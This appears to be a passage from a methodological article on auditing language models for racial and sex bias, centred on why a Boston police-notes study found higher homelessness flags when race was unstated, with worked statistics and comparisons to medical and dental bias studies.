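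To test the first hypothesis, the auditor fits the regression twice, once with a separate coefficient for each named race and once with a single coefficient for "any race named". If the separate coefficients improve the fit by more than chance would explain, the named races differ. This is a joint test because it checks all four races together. To test the second hypothesis, the auditor needs only one contrast, between the average of the named races and "unknown".

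With the same standard errors as before, each rate in the example has a variance of 0.32. Dividing the parts of the squared spread by 0.32 gives approximate test statistics:

| Hypothesis | Squared spread | Test statistic | Threshold at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four named races are equal | 0.97 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| The named average equals "unknown" | 6.05 | 18.9 | 3.8 |
| All five categories are equal | 7.02 | 21.9 | 9.5 |

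The auditor would find strong evidence that unspecified texts differ from the rest, but no clear evidence that the named races differ from one another. The last test is highly significant, and an auditor who looked at it alone and called it "the effect of race" might conclude that the model treats racial groups differently. Schad and colleagues make the same criticism of overall tests in general, because a significant result does not show which groups differ.

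The auditor should also compare every pair of named races (six comparisons for four races) and correct for the number of tests. A joint test can miss a difference confined to one pair and does not give the direction or size of any difference. In the example, the largest pairwise difference is 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.8, which is not significant even before correction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.9 points, so the two races could still differ meaningfully. Young and Matthews likewise found no significant differences in opioid decisions in their first study, but could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

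The average effect of naming a race can also hide differences between groups. If naming a race raised the positive rate by three percentage points for two groups and lowered it by three for the other two, the average effect would be zero. With enough data, the joint test would detect the difference between the groups.

To test whether race effects depend on sex, an auditor would add the interaction terms that the Boston regression left out, but this changes the meaning of the race coefficients. Schad and colleagues explain that each race or sex coefficient then applies only at the reference level of the other variable. With "unknown" as the reference for both, the coefficient for "Black" would compare Black people of unspecified sex with people of unspecified race and sex. To compare Black men with White men, the auditor could combine four coefficients or, more simply, calculate the predicted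 rates for both groups and test the difference directly.

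## Could the gap come from the way the test texts and labels were made?

An auditor has to rule out the test as the cause of the gap before asking why a model would respond to missing race or sex. In the Boston study, GPT-4o wrote the versions of each note, the regression merged two of the three labels, and the researchers tuned some of the prompts by hand. Any of these steps could raise the rate for versions that don't state race or sex, though the published results are evidence against some of these explanations.

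### Removing a race and swapping one

To turn a Black man into a White man, an editor swaps one word. To make his race unknown, the editor has to delete the word or write something in its place. GPT-4o's task also depended on what the officer had written:

| Original note | To create the "unknown" version | To create the four named versions |
|---|---|---|
| States a race | Delete the race or replace it with "unknown" | Keep the original race in one, swap it in three |
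| Does not state a race | Change nothing, or add "race unknown" | Add a race to all four |

In both cases, the four versions that name a race share something that the unknown version lacks. An effect of the editing would therefore make the results for "unknown" differ from those for all four races, which is the pattern Llama 70B showed for homelessness. The Boston design does not rule out the editing as the cause.

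Older research shows that the kind of edit matters. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) took 200 harmless online comments that mentioned Islam and tried four ways of removing the reference. Three members of the team then rated the results.

| Method | Fluent | No longer refers to Islam | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete keywords | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
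| Swap keywords for Christian ones | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Rewrite with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |
| Rewrite with Polyjuice, a smaller model | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |

The team ran the successful edits through a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, from 0 to 1. Swapping Islam for Christianity lowered the score by 0.08 on average, while deleting the reference lowered it by 0.17. The two averages cover different comments, because a comment that one method could edit successfully often defeated another. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier treated all mentions of religion as similarly toxic. If so, deletion lowered the score more because it removed the mention of religion, not because of how the test texts were made.

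Clumsy grammar from deleting race words is an unlikely cause of the Boston gap. In the 2022 study, deletion worked well when the keyword was an adjective, as in "the Muslim woman". It failed when the sentence depended on the keyword. For example, a complaint that an article never mentioned "islam" was left with empty quotation marks. Police notes usually give race as an adjective, and "a male asleep on a bench" is as fluent as "a Black male asleep on a bench".

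### Pronouns and leftover cues

Removing mentions of a person's sex takes more editing, because the pronouns have to change too. The note about the man at the bus station might become "They had two large bags and gave no clear answer when asked where they lived." A model could read this as describing several people. The custom prompt, which Relins and colleagues print in full, asks whether a report involves "persons experiencing" homelessness. One homeless person in a group is enough for a yes, so a text that seems to describe more people gives the model more chances to answer yes.

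Pronoun problems could raise the rate for unknown sex, but they should not affect the comparison between races. Every race value covers the same mix of sexes, so these problems would raise the rates for all five about equally, unless GPT-4o also wrote "they" more often when race was unknown.

The sex results also count against editing as a general explanation. If disruption to the text caused the extra flags, unknown sex should produce more of them than unknown race, because it requires more changes. But in the only sex effect that the article singles out, GPT-4o flagged men slightly more often than people of unknown sex for alcohol dependence.

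An edit that removes a stated race can also leave cues in place, such as a language or a relative's name. If a model labels such a text as if it had named the group the cue suggests, the rate for unspecified texts would be a weighted average of the named groups' rates, so it could not exceed the highest of them. If the named races have rates between 36.6% and 37.9%, leftover cues of this kind cannot produce a rate of 40%. They are more likely to hide a gap by moving the unspecified rate closer to the others.

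### Other changes to the text

When Fryer and colleagues told LaMDA to rewrite a comment so that it was "not about transgender people", it changed a remark that some people are born transgender into one that some people are born left-handed. In another comment, it replaced a Jewish gun-rights group with the National Rifle Association. GPT-4o is far more capable than LaMDA, so the 2022 failure rates don't show how often it would fail. But Boston officers write in shorthand, and a model might tidy that up while changing the race.

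Such errors create a gap only if they are concentrated in the unknown versions. But with one label per text, about nine bad rewrites could produce a three-point gap.

Results from the other configurations are evidence against large accidental differences in wording. All five configurations read the same 1,500 texts, so if the unknown versions had gained a phrase about having nowhere to sleep, GPT-4o should have flagged them more often too. Relins and colleagues report no such pattern for it. It remains possible that only the Llama models responded to a subtler difference in wording.

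### How the notes were chosen

Even perfect editing could produce a gap if the researchers chose the notes using the model's own labels. Suppose 6 of 100 notes are borderline, and the model would flag each of them in half of its possible wordings. A researcher who needs likely cases of homelessness picks these six because the model flagged the officer's original wording. The model flags all six again if the wording stays the same, but only about three if an edit changes it. This produces a gap of about three percentage points even though race has no effect.

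The gap could come from regression to the mean. A case picked for an extreme result tends to give a less extreme one when an incidental detail changes. This would favour the version with race unknown whenever the original note did not mention race, because that version would be closest to the original.

The Boston article does not report how the team knew which of the four vulnerabilities each of the 100 notes represented. The team chose the 500 notes for human coding using labels from Llama 70B with the custom prompt, the configuration that later showed the clear homelessness gap. If the team chose the 100 notes the same way, regression to the mean could explain part of that gap. However, regression to the mean should then have affected all four vulnerabilities, and the article describes the pattern in this configuration only for homelessness.

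### Hesitation counted as a flag

Because the bias test counted inconclusive labels as flags, a model that became less certain when race was missing would seem to flag more people, even if it found no more homelessness. This invented example shows the labels for 100 notes in two versions:

| Label | Race named | Race not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 12 | 15 |
| Negative | 68 | 65 |
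| **Flagged (positive or inconclusive)** | **32** | **35** |

The gap is three points if inconclusive labels count as flags and zero if only positive labels do. The published Boston results combine the two kinds of label, so they don't show which kind increased. More inconclusive labels could plausibly explain the gap, since the models tended to mark notes inconclusive when people had marked them negative.

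There are also reasons to group the labels as the team did. The custom prompt reserves "inconclusive" for evidence that is "best explained by" homelessness but does not confirm it, so the label requires more than mere doubt. With that prompt, Llama 70B's labels often differed from the human coders' on whether a note was inconclusive or positive. Merging the two labels keeps those differences out of the bias test.

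If the bias test used majority labels, the rule for combining ten runs could enlarge a small change. A note needs at least six negative runs to avoid a flag, because a note without a majority label counts as inconclusive. If a model gives a label other than negative on 40% of runs, the rule flags the note 37% of the time. If the share of such runs rises to 45%, the rule flags the note 50% of the time, so a five-point change becomes a change of about 13 points. When the share is far from half, the rule shrinks changes instead. For example, if the share rises from 5% to 10%, the rule still almost never flags the note.

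Unusable answers could also contribute to the gap. When a model did not give its label in the required format, the software prompted it again up to three times before recording the label as missing. If labels were missing more often for one version of the notes, and mostly for notes the model would have labelled negative, the flag rate among that version's remaining notes would rise. The article does not report how many labels were missing for each version.

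In their later study of British incident logs, Relins and Birks used four levels of evidence: none, weak, moderate and strong, where "weak" means that another explanation fits better. An auditor using this scale could see whether leaving race out moves texts from "none" to "weak", which would suggest hesitation, or all the way to "strong".

### Bias from human coders

Human coders can introduce bias when an audit uses their labels as the standard. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compared how language models and careful human coders coded interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The language models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. Simpler models trained on the human coding made smaller and less biased errors.

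Their result shows that a model can mislabel some people's stories more than others' in real data. It does not show why, because people in different circumstances tell different stories, and some may be harder to code. The result also depends on the human labels, because if the coders misread one group, the comparison would count the model's correct labels as errors.

The Boston bias test avoids this problem. No human label enters the comparison, so biased coders could not have created the gap directly.

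People could still have influenced the gap through the custom prompts. None of the instructions mention race or sex, but they might suit some texts better than others. If most of the notes used for tuning named a race, the team would have written rules that stopped the model from over-flagging those notes, and the rules might work less well on notes that don't name one.

This would fit the apparent lack of a gap under the codebook prompts. Relins and colleagues did not document the intermediate prompts or test which instructions improved accuracy, so readers cannot use the published results to link the gap to any particular rule. After the British study, Relins and Birks warned that such prompts are partly specific to one dataset and one model.

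Training a model on existing labels can introduce bias more directly. The British team trained a small Llama model on 10,000 classifications of Boston notes by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o-mini flagged people of unspecified race more often, the Llama model could have learned to do the same. The Boston study used its models without such extra training, so bias learned this way cannot explain its results.

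### Markedness

Writers often leave the usual case unstated. They may write "a CEO" for a man but "a female CEO" for a woman, and American writers mention a person's race more often when the person is not White. Linguists call the unstated default "unmarked" and the stated case "marked". Because "a White CEO" is an unusual phrase, a model might respond to the odd wording rather than the person's race.

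Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, propose this as the explanation for a surprising result. They filled sentence templates with words for six racial groups and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Some templates praised or criticised a group's culture, while others were neutral job descriptions with a race added before the job title. The correct label was the same for every group, so the team could count how often a model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative. They then compared each group with the average:

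gap for a group = error rate for that group − average error rate of all six groups

With the templates about culture, most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than average, and every model wrongly labelled them as positive less often than average. The pattern was similar whether the team trained the models for the task or only prompted them, although the prompted results were noisier. Newer models tended to show smaller differences. Averaged over three sets of templates, the difference in wrong negative labels between the highest and lowest groups was 20.7 points for Llama-2 13B and 2.0 points for the newer Llama-3 8B.

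Some evidence supports the markedness explanation. Kohankhaki and colleagues found similar patterns for sentences that named heterosexual people and, less consistently, men, who are also unmarked groups. But many models also gave too many negative labels to sentences about African Americans. Writers commonly state when someone is African American, so odd wording does not explain those errors.

The wording of the templates could also explain the gap. One template praises a "splendid show" of a group's heritage. With "White" filled in, it resembles a white nationalist slogan, and a model might label it negative for that reason. The job descriptions avoid this problem. On those, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models gave clearly more negative labels to text about White people, but every model still gave it fewer positive labels.

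The study did not test a version of the texts without race, so it cannot show how naming White people differs from naming no race. The team suggests comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO". To confirm that markedness is the cause, they would probably need to train a model from scratch on text that states race consistently, which they consider too costly for now.

Markedness does not fit the Boston results well. If the gap came from the oddness of naming the default group, "White" should change the label more than "Black", "Hispanic" or "Asian". Instead, all four lowered Llama 70B's homelessness rate by similar amounts. The direction is also unexpected, because naming White people led to more negative labels in the template study but fewer homelessness flags in Boston. "White male" is also a common description in police writing, so patterns from general web text may not apply. If naming any race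 were unusual in these notes, that could explain why all four races differed from "unknown", but that would be a mention effect rather than markedness.

Because of markedness, swapping one group's name for another's is not always a neutral edit. Fryer and colleagues replaced "transgender" with "cisgender" (not transgender) in some comments. They point out that a phrase such as "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind, because writers normally just say "athletes". Raters judged that swapping keywords had removed the topic from fewer than half of 20 comments about transgender people.

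### Different cues for the same group

The Boston test indicated race in only one way, by having GPT-4o write it into the note. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether different cues for the same group give the same result. They used about 14,400 questions asking for healthcare, salary or legal advice and added one of four cues that the user was Black or White:

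- a first name
- African American English, compared with standard English
- earlier conversations by a person of that race
- a direct statement of race

The team gave the questions to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. For each question, they calculated how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then correlated the shifts from different cues, with 1 meaning that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it indicated. Different cues for the same race had an average correlation of about 0.66, while the same cue for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. Measuring every shift from the same no-cue answers raises both figures, but it does not explain the difference between them.

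The choice of cue could reverse the result. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made a positive answer more likely for Black users than for White users, while others made it less likely. An audit using only one cue would have reported one of these results as the model's racial disparity.

One reason is that some cues convey race much more clearly than others. When the team asked Llama-3.1 8B to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.4% of the time when the text stated their race. It did so about 14.8% of the time from dialect, at most 11.5% from names and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Otherwise, it nearly always guessed White. If the Llama models in Boston were similar, subtle cues in a note that didn't state race would probably have had little effect.

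These experiments concern the person asking for advice, not someone described in a police note, so the figures may not carry over. They still limit what can be concluded from the Boston result. The gap between "unknown" and the four specified races was found with race stated in the text, and a test that used people's names instead might find a different gap or none. The results for the four races were also similar, as one would expect if the form of the cue mattered more than the race, whether because of an editing artefact or a mention effect.

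Cues also changed how hard the text was to read, which affected the models' answers independently of race. Earlier conversations raised the reading level by about five US school grades, while African American English lowered it by 0.65 of a grade. Adding or deleting a single adjective barely changes the reading level, so reading difficulty could explain the Boston gap only if GPT-4o rewrote much more of the notes than the mention of race.

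## Can leaving out race or sex change the model's answer by itself?

Even if the auditors had edited every text perfectly, the model might still label the unspecified versions differently. The man on the bench at the bus station is the same man whether or not the officer wrote down his race, but without it the model has one fact fewer to work with. It could respond in three ways:

- **Filling in:** The model guesses that the man is White, for example, and labels the note as if the officer had written "a White male".
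- **Mention effect:** Naming any race changes the label. "Black male", "White male" and "Asian male" all make a homelessness label less likely, by about the same amount.
- **Hesitation:** The note describes the man less fully, so the model is less sure of its answer and chooses "inconclusive" more often.

The Boston bias test counted inconclusive labels as flags, so a model that reacts to the mention of race itself can have the same flag rates as one that hesitates when a description has little detail. If the model is hesitating, leaving out the man's age or clothing should also produce more flags, and the extra flags should be inconclusive labels. If it is reacting to the mention of race, leaving out other details should make little difference.

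Stating a person's race could plausibly change the model's answer for two reasons. Developers train models to be careful about race, so a model might need stronger evidence to apply an unflattering label when the text states the person's race. A stated race might also suggest that the officer saw the person clearly. The Boston study did not test either explanation.

### Could "unknown" mean "unidentified"?

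**Hypothesis:** a model may read "person of unknown race" in a police report as "unidentified person", and treat that as a sign of homelessness.

Officers may write "unknown" for someone who carries no identification, refuses to give a name or leaves before they arrive. People without identification are more likely to be homeless. If a model has learned to associate "unknown" with homelessness, it may treat "race unknown" in "a male, race unknown, asleep on a bench" as extra evidence that the man is homeless. It would then classify such people as homeless more often, for a reason unrelated to race.

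The hypothesis would explain why Llama 70B showed the pattern for homelessness but not for the other three vulnerabilities. It fits the other models' results less well. Llama 8B showed a similar pattern for alcohol dependence, though a lack of identification is not obviously evidence of that, and GPT-4o did not show the pattern at all. The hypothesis also requires that the rewritten notes contain the word "unknown", which the models could not have misread if GPT-4o simply deleted the race.

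### The limits of filling in

Filling in makes a prediction that an auditor can check. Suppose a model flags one note 30% of the time when the man is Black and 20% of the time when he is White. With no race stated, it guesses Black on a quarter of runs and White on the rest, then labels the note accordingly. The unspecified rate is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 20% = 22.5%. In general:

u = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

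- **u** is the flag rate for the note when race is not stated.
- **p₁ to pₖ** are the flag rates for the same note when it names each of the k groups.
- **w₁ to wₖ** are the probabilities that the model guesses each group. They add up to 1.

If the model guesses a race when none is stated, its rate for the unspecified note is a weighted average of the named groups' rates, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. If the unspecified rate for a single note is outside that range by more than chance allows, guessing cannot explain it. This conclusion requires that a guessed race affect the label exactly as a stated one would, and that the model guess only groups in the test. For example, a model that guessed "Native American", which was not one of the four races in the Boston study, could produce a rate outside the range for those four.

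The limit applies to one text at a time, but audits usually report averages over many texts, and an average can escape it. This applies equally to leftover cues, which work by prompting a guess. Here is an example with two texts:

| | Rate if Black | Rate if White | Model's guess | Unspecified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 60% | 40% | Black | 60% |
| Text 2 | 40% | 60% | White | 60% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** | | **60%** |

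Each unspecified rate is within the range for its own text, yet the average is ten points above the average for either group. This happens because the model guesses whichever group has the higher rate in that text. Across many texts, the average unspecified rate U has two parts:

U = Σ (average w × average p) + Σ Cov(w, p)

The sums run over the groups. The first part is a weighted average of the groups' overall rates, so it stays within their range. The second part adds up the covariances, which measure whether the model guesses a group more often in texts where that group's rate is high. In the example, the first part is 50% and each of the two covariances adds five points.

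If the model makes the same guess for every text, the covariances are zero. For example, a model that always assumed people were White would have an unspecified rate equal to its White rate. The average unspecified rate can fall outside the range of the average named rates only if the guesses vary from text to text along with the rates. That could happen if a detail that made the model guess a certain race also made it more likely to flag people of that race, as might happen if the same stereotype affected both. Even then, the average unspecified rate cannot exceed the average of each text's highest named rate.

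### What this means for the Boston result

In Llama 70B's homelessness result, every named race was at least 2.07 points below "unknown". This is strong evidence that the model neither defaults to the same race for every note nor guesses races in a fixed mix.

The model's guesses about race could still vary from note to note. For these guesses to explain the result, the rates with race unspecified would have to exceed those of the closest race by a total of 207 points across the 100 notes, or about 21 points per note if only ten notes were borderline. The model would have to guess races with much higher rates in those ten notes. The differences between races would also have to nearly cancel out over all 100 notes, because the averages for the named races are within 1.37 points of each other.

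That is possible, but a mention effect is a simpler explanation because it requires only that naming a race lowers the flag rate by two or three points. However, an effect of the editing would produce the same pattern, so the case against filling in does not by itself establish a mention effect.

The published results do not include the rates for individual notes that an auditor would need to apply the stricter limit. Filling in could also explain another result in the study. GPT-4o flagged men for alcohol dependence about two points more often than people of unknown sex. If it flagged women less often than people of unknown sex, then the rate for unknown sex was between the rates for men and women, as expected if the model was filling in the missing sex.

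### Removing gender from medical texts

Several medical experiments include a version without the patient's gender. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 50 messages from cancer patients and 50 health questions from Reddit. Llama-3-8B rewrote each one twice, once with the gender swapped and once with it removed. Four models (GPT-4, two Llama models and the medical model Palmyra-Med) and medical students then decided whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive a resource such as a test.

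For the Reddit questions, the majority of the models agreed with the majority of the students this often:

| Decision | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 54% | 50% | 42% |
| Visit | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Resource | 52% | 50% | 66% |

Removing gender gave the lowest agreement for one decision and the highest for another. These differences were only a few texts out of 50, and neither result differed significantly from the original. Agreement can also change because the students answered differently.

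The team concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to changes in gender and style. They based this on mutual information, a measure of how well the answers to one version predict the answers to another. However, mutual information is also low when a model or student gives nearly the same answer to every text. If a model's answers never change between versions, the mutual information is 1 bit when it answers yes to half of the texts, but only 0.14 bits when it answers yes to 2% of them. The models almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended resources, so low mutual information on those decisions is weak evidence that removing gender changed their answers.

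*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, measured accuracy instead. The team excluded cases such as pregnancy, in which gender is relevant, and had GPT-4o swap or remove the patient's gender in texts from four medical datasets. Five models made the same three decisions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of three physicians who had read the original text.

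To guard against edits that changed the medical facts, the team repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the edit. This left 515 to 605 cases for each comparison. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original text in percentage points, averaged over the three decisions.

| | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 |
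| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.9 | −15.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.8 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −9.5 | −11.4 |
| Physicians | +0.2 | +0.3 |

If missing information caused the losses, they should have been much larger when gender was removed than when it was swapped, because a swapped text still states a gender. For most of the five models, the losses were similar. Removal was worse for four of them, by less than two points for three and by 4.6 points for MedGemma.

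Even that extra loss may not come from the missing gender, because removing gender changes more of the wording. "He is" becomes "they are", and "a 66-year-old male" becomes "a 66-year-old patient". The study also had no control in which GPT-4o reworded a text without changing its gender or tone, so the large losses for DeepSeek and Qwen could come from the rewriting itself.

Accuracy also does not show whether a change leads to too much care or too little. A model loses the same accuracy whether it wrongly sends five more patients to a clinic or wrongly keeps five more at home. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the models often recommended more unnecessary care for the edited texts overall, but this varied by model and decision.

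### A blank field and a missing field

These experiments compare one unspecified version with versions that name a group. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) compares two unspecified versions with each other. The researchers gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, always with the same description of a 42-year-old with a toothache. Ten versions of the prompt named a race and sex. An eleventh listed both as "Not stated", and a twelfth left out both fields.

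The table shows how often each model's answer differed from its answer to the "Not stated" version. The percentages in the third column come from the team's counts of changed answers out of 705 X-rays.

| Model | Answer | Fields left out | Race and sex named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Invasiveness of treatment | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Confidence | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prognosis | 5.2% | 6.2% |
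| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Confidence | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Invasiveness of treatment | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Confidence | 6.5% | 5.0% |

Deleting the race and sex fields when they contained no information changed the answers about as often as filling them in. For GPT-5.4, deleting them changed the answers more often.

Some of these changes are probably noise. The team ran each prompt only once, at temperature zero, which does not guarantee identical answers from a hosted model, and they did not measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Gemini's answers did not shift significantly more in one direction than the other, as one would expect from noise. In all four GPT-5.4 and Claude results in the table, the changes went more in one direction than chance would explain, so these two models responded to the form of the prompt.

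Saravi and colleagues suggest that an empty field may lead the model to treat demographic information as relevant to the task. If so, the topic of race can affect a model's answer even when the text names no race. An auditor who finds a gap between "race unknown" and the named races therefore cannot assume that the gap would be the same if the text did not mention race.

The difference also matters for the two medical text studies, which both describe their edit as gender removal but tested different things. In an example printed in MedPerturb, the version without gender still contains the label "Gender:" with nothing after it. In the 2026 triage study, GPT-4o was instructed to delete the field.

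### Withholding race and sex from a model that writes explanations

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on a different task, explaining decisions to the people affected. The decisions, such as refusing a loan, followed from a simpler statistical model's prediction that the person would do badly, for example by defaulting on a loan or failing the bar exam. The team used real data on 100 people from each of four datasets. They compared explanations written from prompts that gave protected attributes such as race, sex and age, withheld them, or replaced one with another value.

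Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations of law school rejections show both a mention effect and differential treatment. The model sometimes added that race and gender had played no part in the decision, doing so for 12% of White applicants and 38% of non-White applicants. These disclaimers almost disappeared when the prompt withheld race and gender. Relabelling the non-White applicants as White cut the disclaimer rate for them from 38% to 10%, so the race in the prompt caused most of the difference between the groups.

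As expected, the explanations had fewer disclaimers about race when the prompt didn't specify race than when it named either group. Each explanation was limited to 250 words, so the disclaimers also left less room for other content. For non-White applicants, the explanations covered 28.0% of the less important facts about the applicant when the prompt withheld race and gender, and 14.7% when it gave them.

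Withholding the attributes made a different model, GPT-4o-mini, less accurate. The model used data from a survey of Saudi employees to explain decisions to deny a promotion. Of the facts it stated about women, 95.6% were correct when the prompt included the protected attributes and 84.2% were correct when it left them out. One common error was to replace an employee's answer with the most common answer among successful employees. For example, the model told people who had received outside job offers that they had received few. It made this kind of error in 6 of 38 cases with the attributes and 20 of 38 without them.

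Here the model filled in an invented fact about someone's job offers, not their race or sex. It is not clear why hiding sex, age and health would cause this. A different model, Ministral 14B, showed the opposite effect. For young employees, it more often misdescribed the effect of work experience on the decision when the prompt gave the protected attributes.

These effects are on the content of explanations and may not carry over to a yes-or-no label. They are still relevant to Boston because the models there wrote notes about each narrative before labelling it. If mentioning race changed which facts a model put in its notes, it could also change the label.

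### Do models hesitate when a description is thin?

Saravi and colleagues let the models answer that they were unable to determine a diagnosis. Only GPT-5.4 ever did so:

| Version of the prompt | Share of X-rays "unable to determine" |
|---|---|
| Race and sex fields left out | 4.0% |
| Race and sex "Not stated" | 2.8% |
| Race and sex named (average of ten versions) | 2.5% |

The version without the fields had the highest rate of all twelve. This resembles the Boston pattern, and under the Boston scoring rule, unspecified patients would have had a higher flag rate. But the difference is small, about 28 X-rays compared with an average of 18, and the differences among the three kinds of prompt were not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

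How often GPT-5.4 was unable to decide depended much more on the X-ray than on the prompt. It was undecided in 14.2% of cases where dental experts had marked no disease, but in only 0.1% of cases where the main problem was deep decay. If leaving out race makes a model undecided more often, the effect should also appear mostly in notes where the evidence is already ambiguous, such as the one about the man on the bench.

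Uncertain wording can change a decision in either direction. The 2026 triage study included versions with hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". In the cases where the physicians' decision did not change, hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 2.1 for removing gender. In one example from Gourabathina and colleagues, a patient with stomach pain sounded less sure about the symptoms, and all five models switched to recommending a test or other resource. In another, a cancer patient with trouble swallowing sounded less sure, and four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and a resource, although the physicians still recommended them.

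"Race unknown" also expresses uncertainty, but about the person's race rather than the evidence. If models respond to it as they do to hedged symptoms, they would flag some notes they otherwise wouldn't and stop flagging others. The average would rise only if more notes gained a flag than lost one.

In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) generated 2,000 stories that left out the characters' demographics and had Google's Gemini rate each character's intellect, appearance and power as low, neutral or high. "Neutral" meant that the story gave too little information to judge. For appearance, all the methods they tried were much more accurate on neutral characters than on the others, possibly because the models tended to avoid low and high ratings. The effect of this tendency on an audit depends on the scoring, and here it produces a middle rating rather than a flag.

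Jaipersaud and colleagues also tested how sensitive the ratings were to characters' demographics. They compared three ways of prompting a language model. Asking Gemini directly for a rating was the most accurate method but also the least fair. A method that first turned each sentence into a list of words describing the character was fairer but less accurate. This ranking does not show whether adding any identity changes a rating or only some identities do.

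### Which identity do models assume?

To fill in a missing race or sex, the model has to guess. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B to guess a user's race, it nearly always answered White unless the text stated that the user was Black. But a model that gives this answer when asked may not make the same guess when classifying text for signs of homelessness. If the Boston models had treated "unknown" as White, the rates for the two would have been the same.

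Another way to look for a default is to check which stated race or sex gives answers closest to those given when it is left out. In the dental study, stating that the patient was White changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnosis from its "Not stated" answer in 12.0% of cases, the lowest figure for any race. The highest was 15.5%, for Hispanic patients. This would fit a White default, but the differences between races could easily be chance (p = 0.10). If Claude had treated unspecified patients as White, stating that the patient was White should have changed the diagnosis no more often than running the same prompt twice does, but the team did not measure how often that happens.

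Models might also infer a person's sex or race from other facts in a text. Van den Bulck and colleagues found little sign of this in one task, in which GPT-4.1 explained to Portuguese students why they had to take remedial classes. Its explanations were less positive for boys than for girls (0.37 compared with 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1), and relabelling girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. When the prompt left out sex, the difference was no longer significant. If GPT-4.1 had inferred each student's sex from the rest of the record and responded to it in the same way, the gap should have remained.

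When the text omits race or sex, a gap between groups can remain even if the model has not guessed the missing information. For example, GPT-4o-mini's description of how the most important fact about a Saudi employee had affected the decision was correct for 70% of men but only 37% of women. The main reason was that it nearly always misinterpreted one to five years of work experience, which 53% of the women had but only 26% of the men.

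### Does the unspecified version stand apart?

In some experiments the unspecified version falls outside the range of the named groups, but the outcomes differ and so does the direction.

| Experiment | Outcome | Position of the unspecified version |
|---|---|---|
| Boston notes, Llama 70B | Homelessness flags | Above all four races |
| Dental X-rays, GPT-5.4 | "Unable to determine" | Above all ten groups with the fields left out, near their average with "Not stated" |
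| Law school rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Disclaimers about race and gender | Below White and non-White applicants |
| MedPerturb, Reddit questions | Agreement with students | Below both gendered versions for managing at home, above both for resources |
| Medical triage, 2026 | Accuracy | Below both gendered versions in four of five models |

Only the first two rows measure similar outcomes, since both include uncertain answers. Both outcomes are higher in the unspecified version. Hesitation could explain the two results, but the evidence is thin because the dental difference is only about ten X-rays and the Boston article does not separate inconclusive labels from positive ones. If the extra Boston flags were mostly positive labels, hesitation would be a poor explanation, and a mention effect or a misreading of "unknown" would be more likely.

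## What does unequal treatment between named groups look like?

If a model treats racial groups differently, texts that name different races should get different labels, whether or not texts that leave race out stand apart. In this invented example, two models check the bus-station note for homelessness:

| Race in the note | Model A: positive rate | Model B: positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 40% | 37% |
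| Black | 37% | 41% |
| White | 37% | 33% |

Model A flags more people when race is not stated, but it flags Black and White men at the same rate. Model B flags Black men eight points more often than White men, and its rate when race is not stated is midway between the two. An auditor who only compared each race with "not stated" would find gaps of three points for Model A and four for Model B, and might think the models had the same problem.

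A gap between two named groups is good evidence of differential treatment if it meets five conditions:

- The texts are identical except for the group they name.
- The gap is larger than chance and the noise floor can explain.
- The labels change mostly in one direction.
- The gap remains when the auditor rewords the text or the instructions, or indicates the group in another way.
- The task gives no good reason for the difference.

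GPT-4o's results for alcohol dependence in Boston do not yet meet these conditions, because the article compares Black people and men only with "unknown".

The last condition is harder to judge for sex than for race. For example, a doctor should consider pregnancy when a woman has abdominal pain, but not when a man does. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They assumed that a patient's race and sex should not affect the result, because the triage guidelines have no separate rules for either, but accepted that sex may sometimes justify a different decision. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, addressed this by excluding obstetric cases and leaving 22 other sex-linked cases out of the comparison.

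### How often labels change, and in which direction
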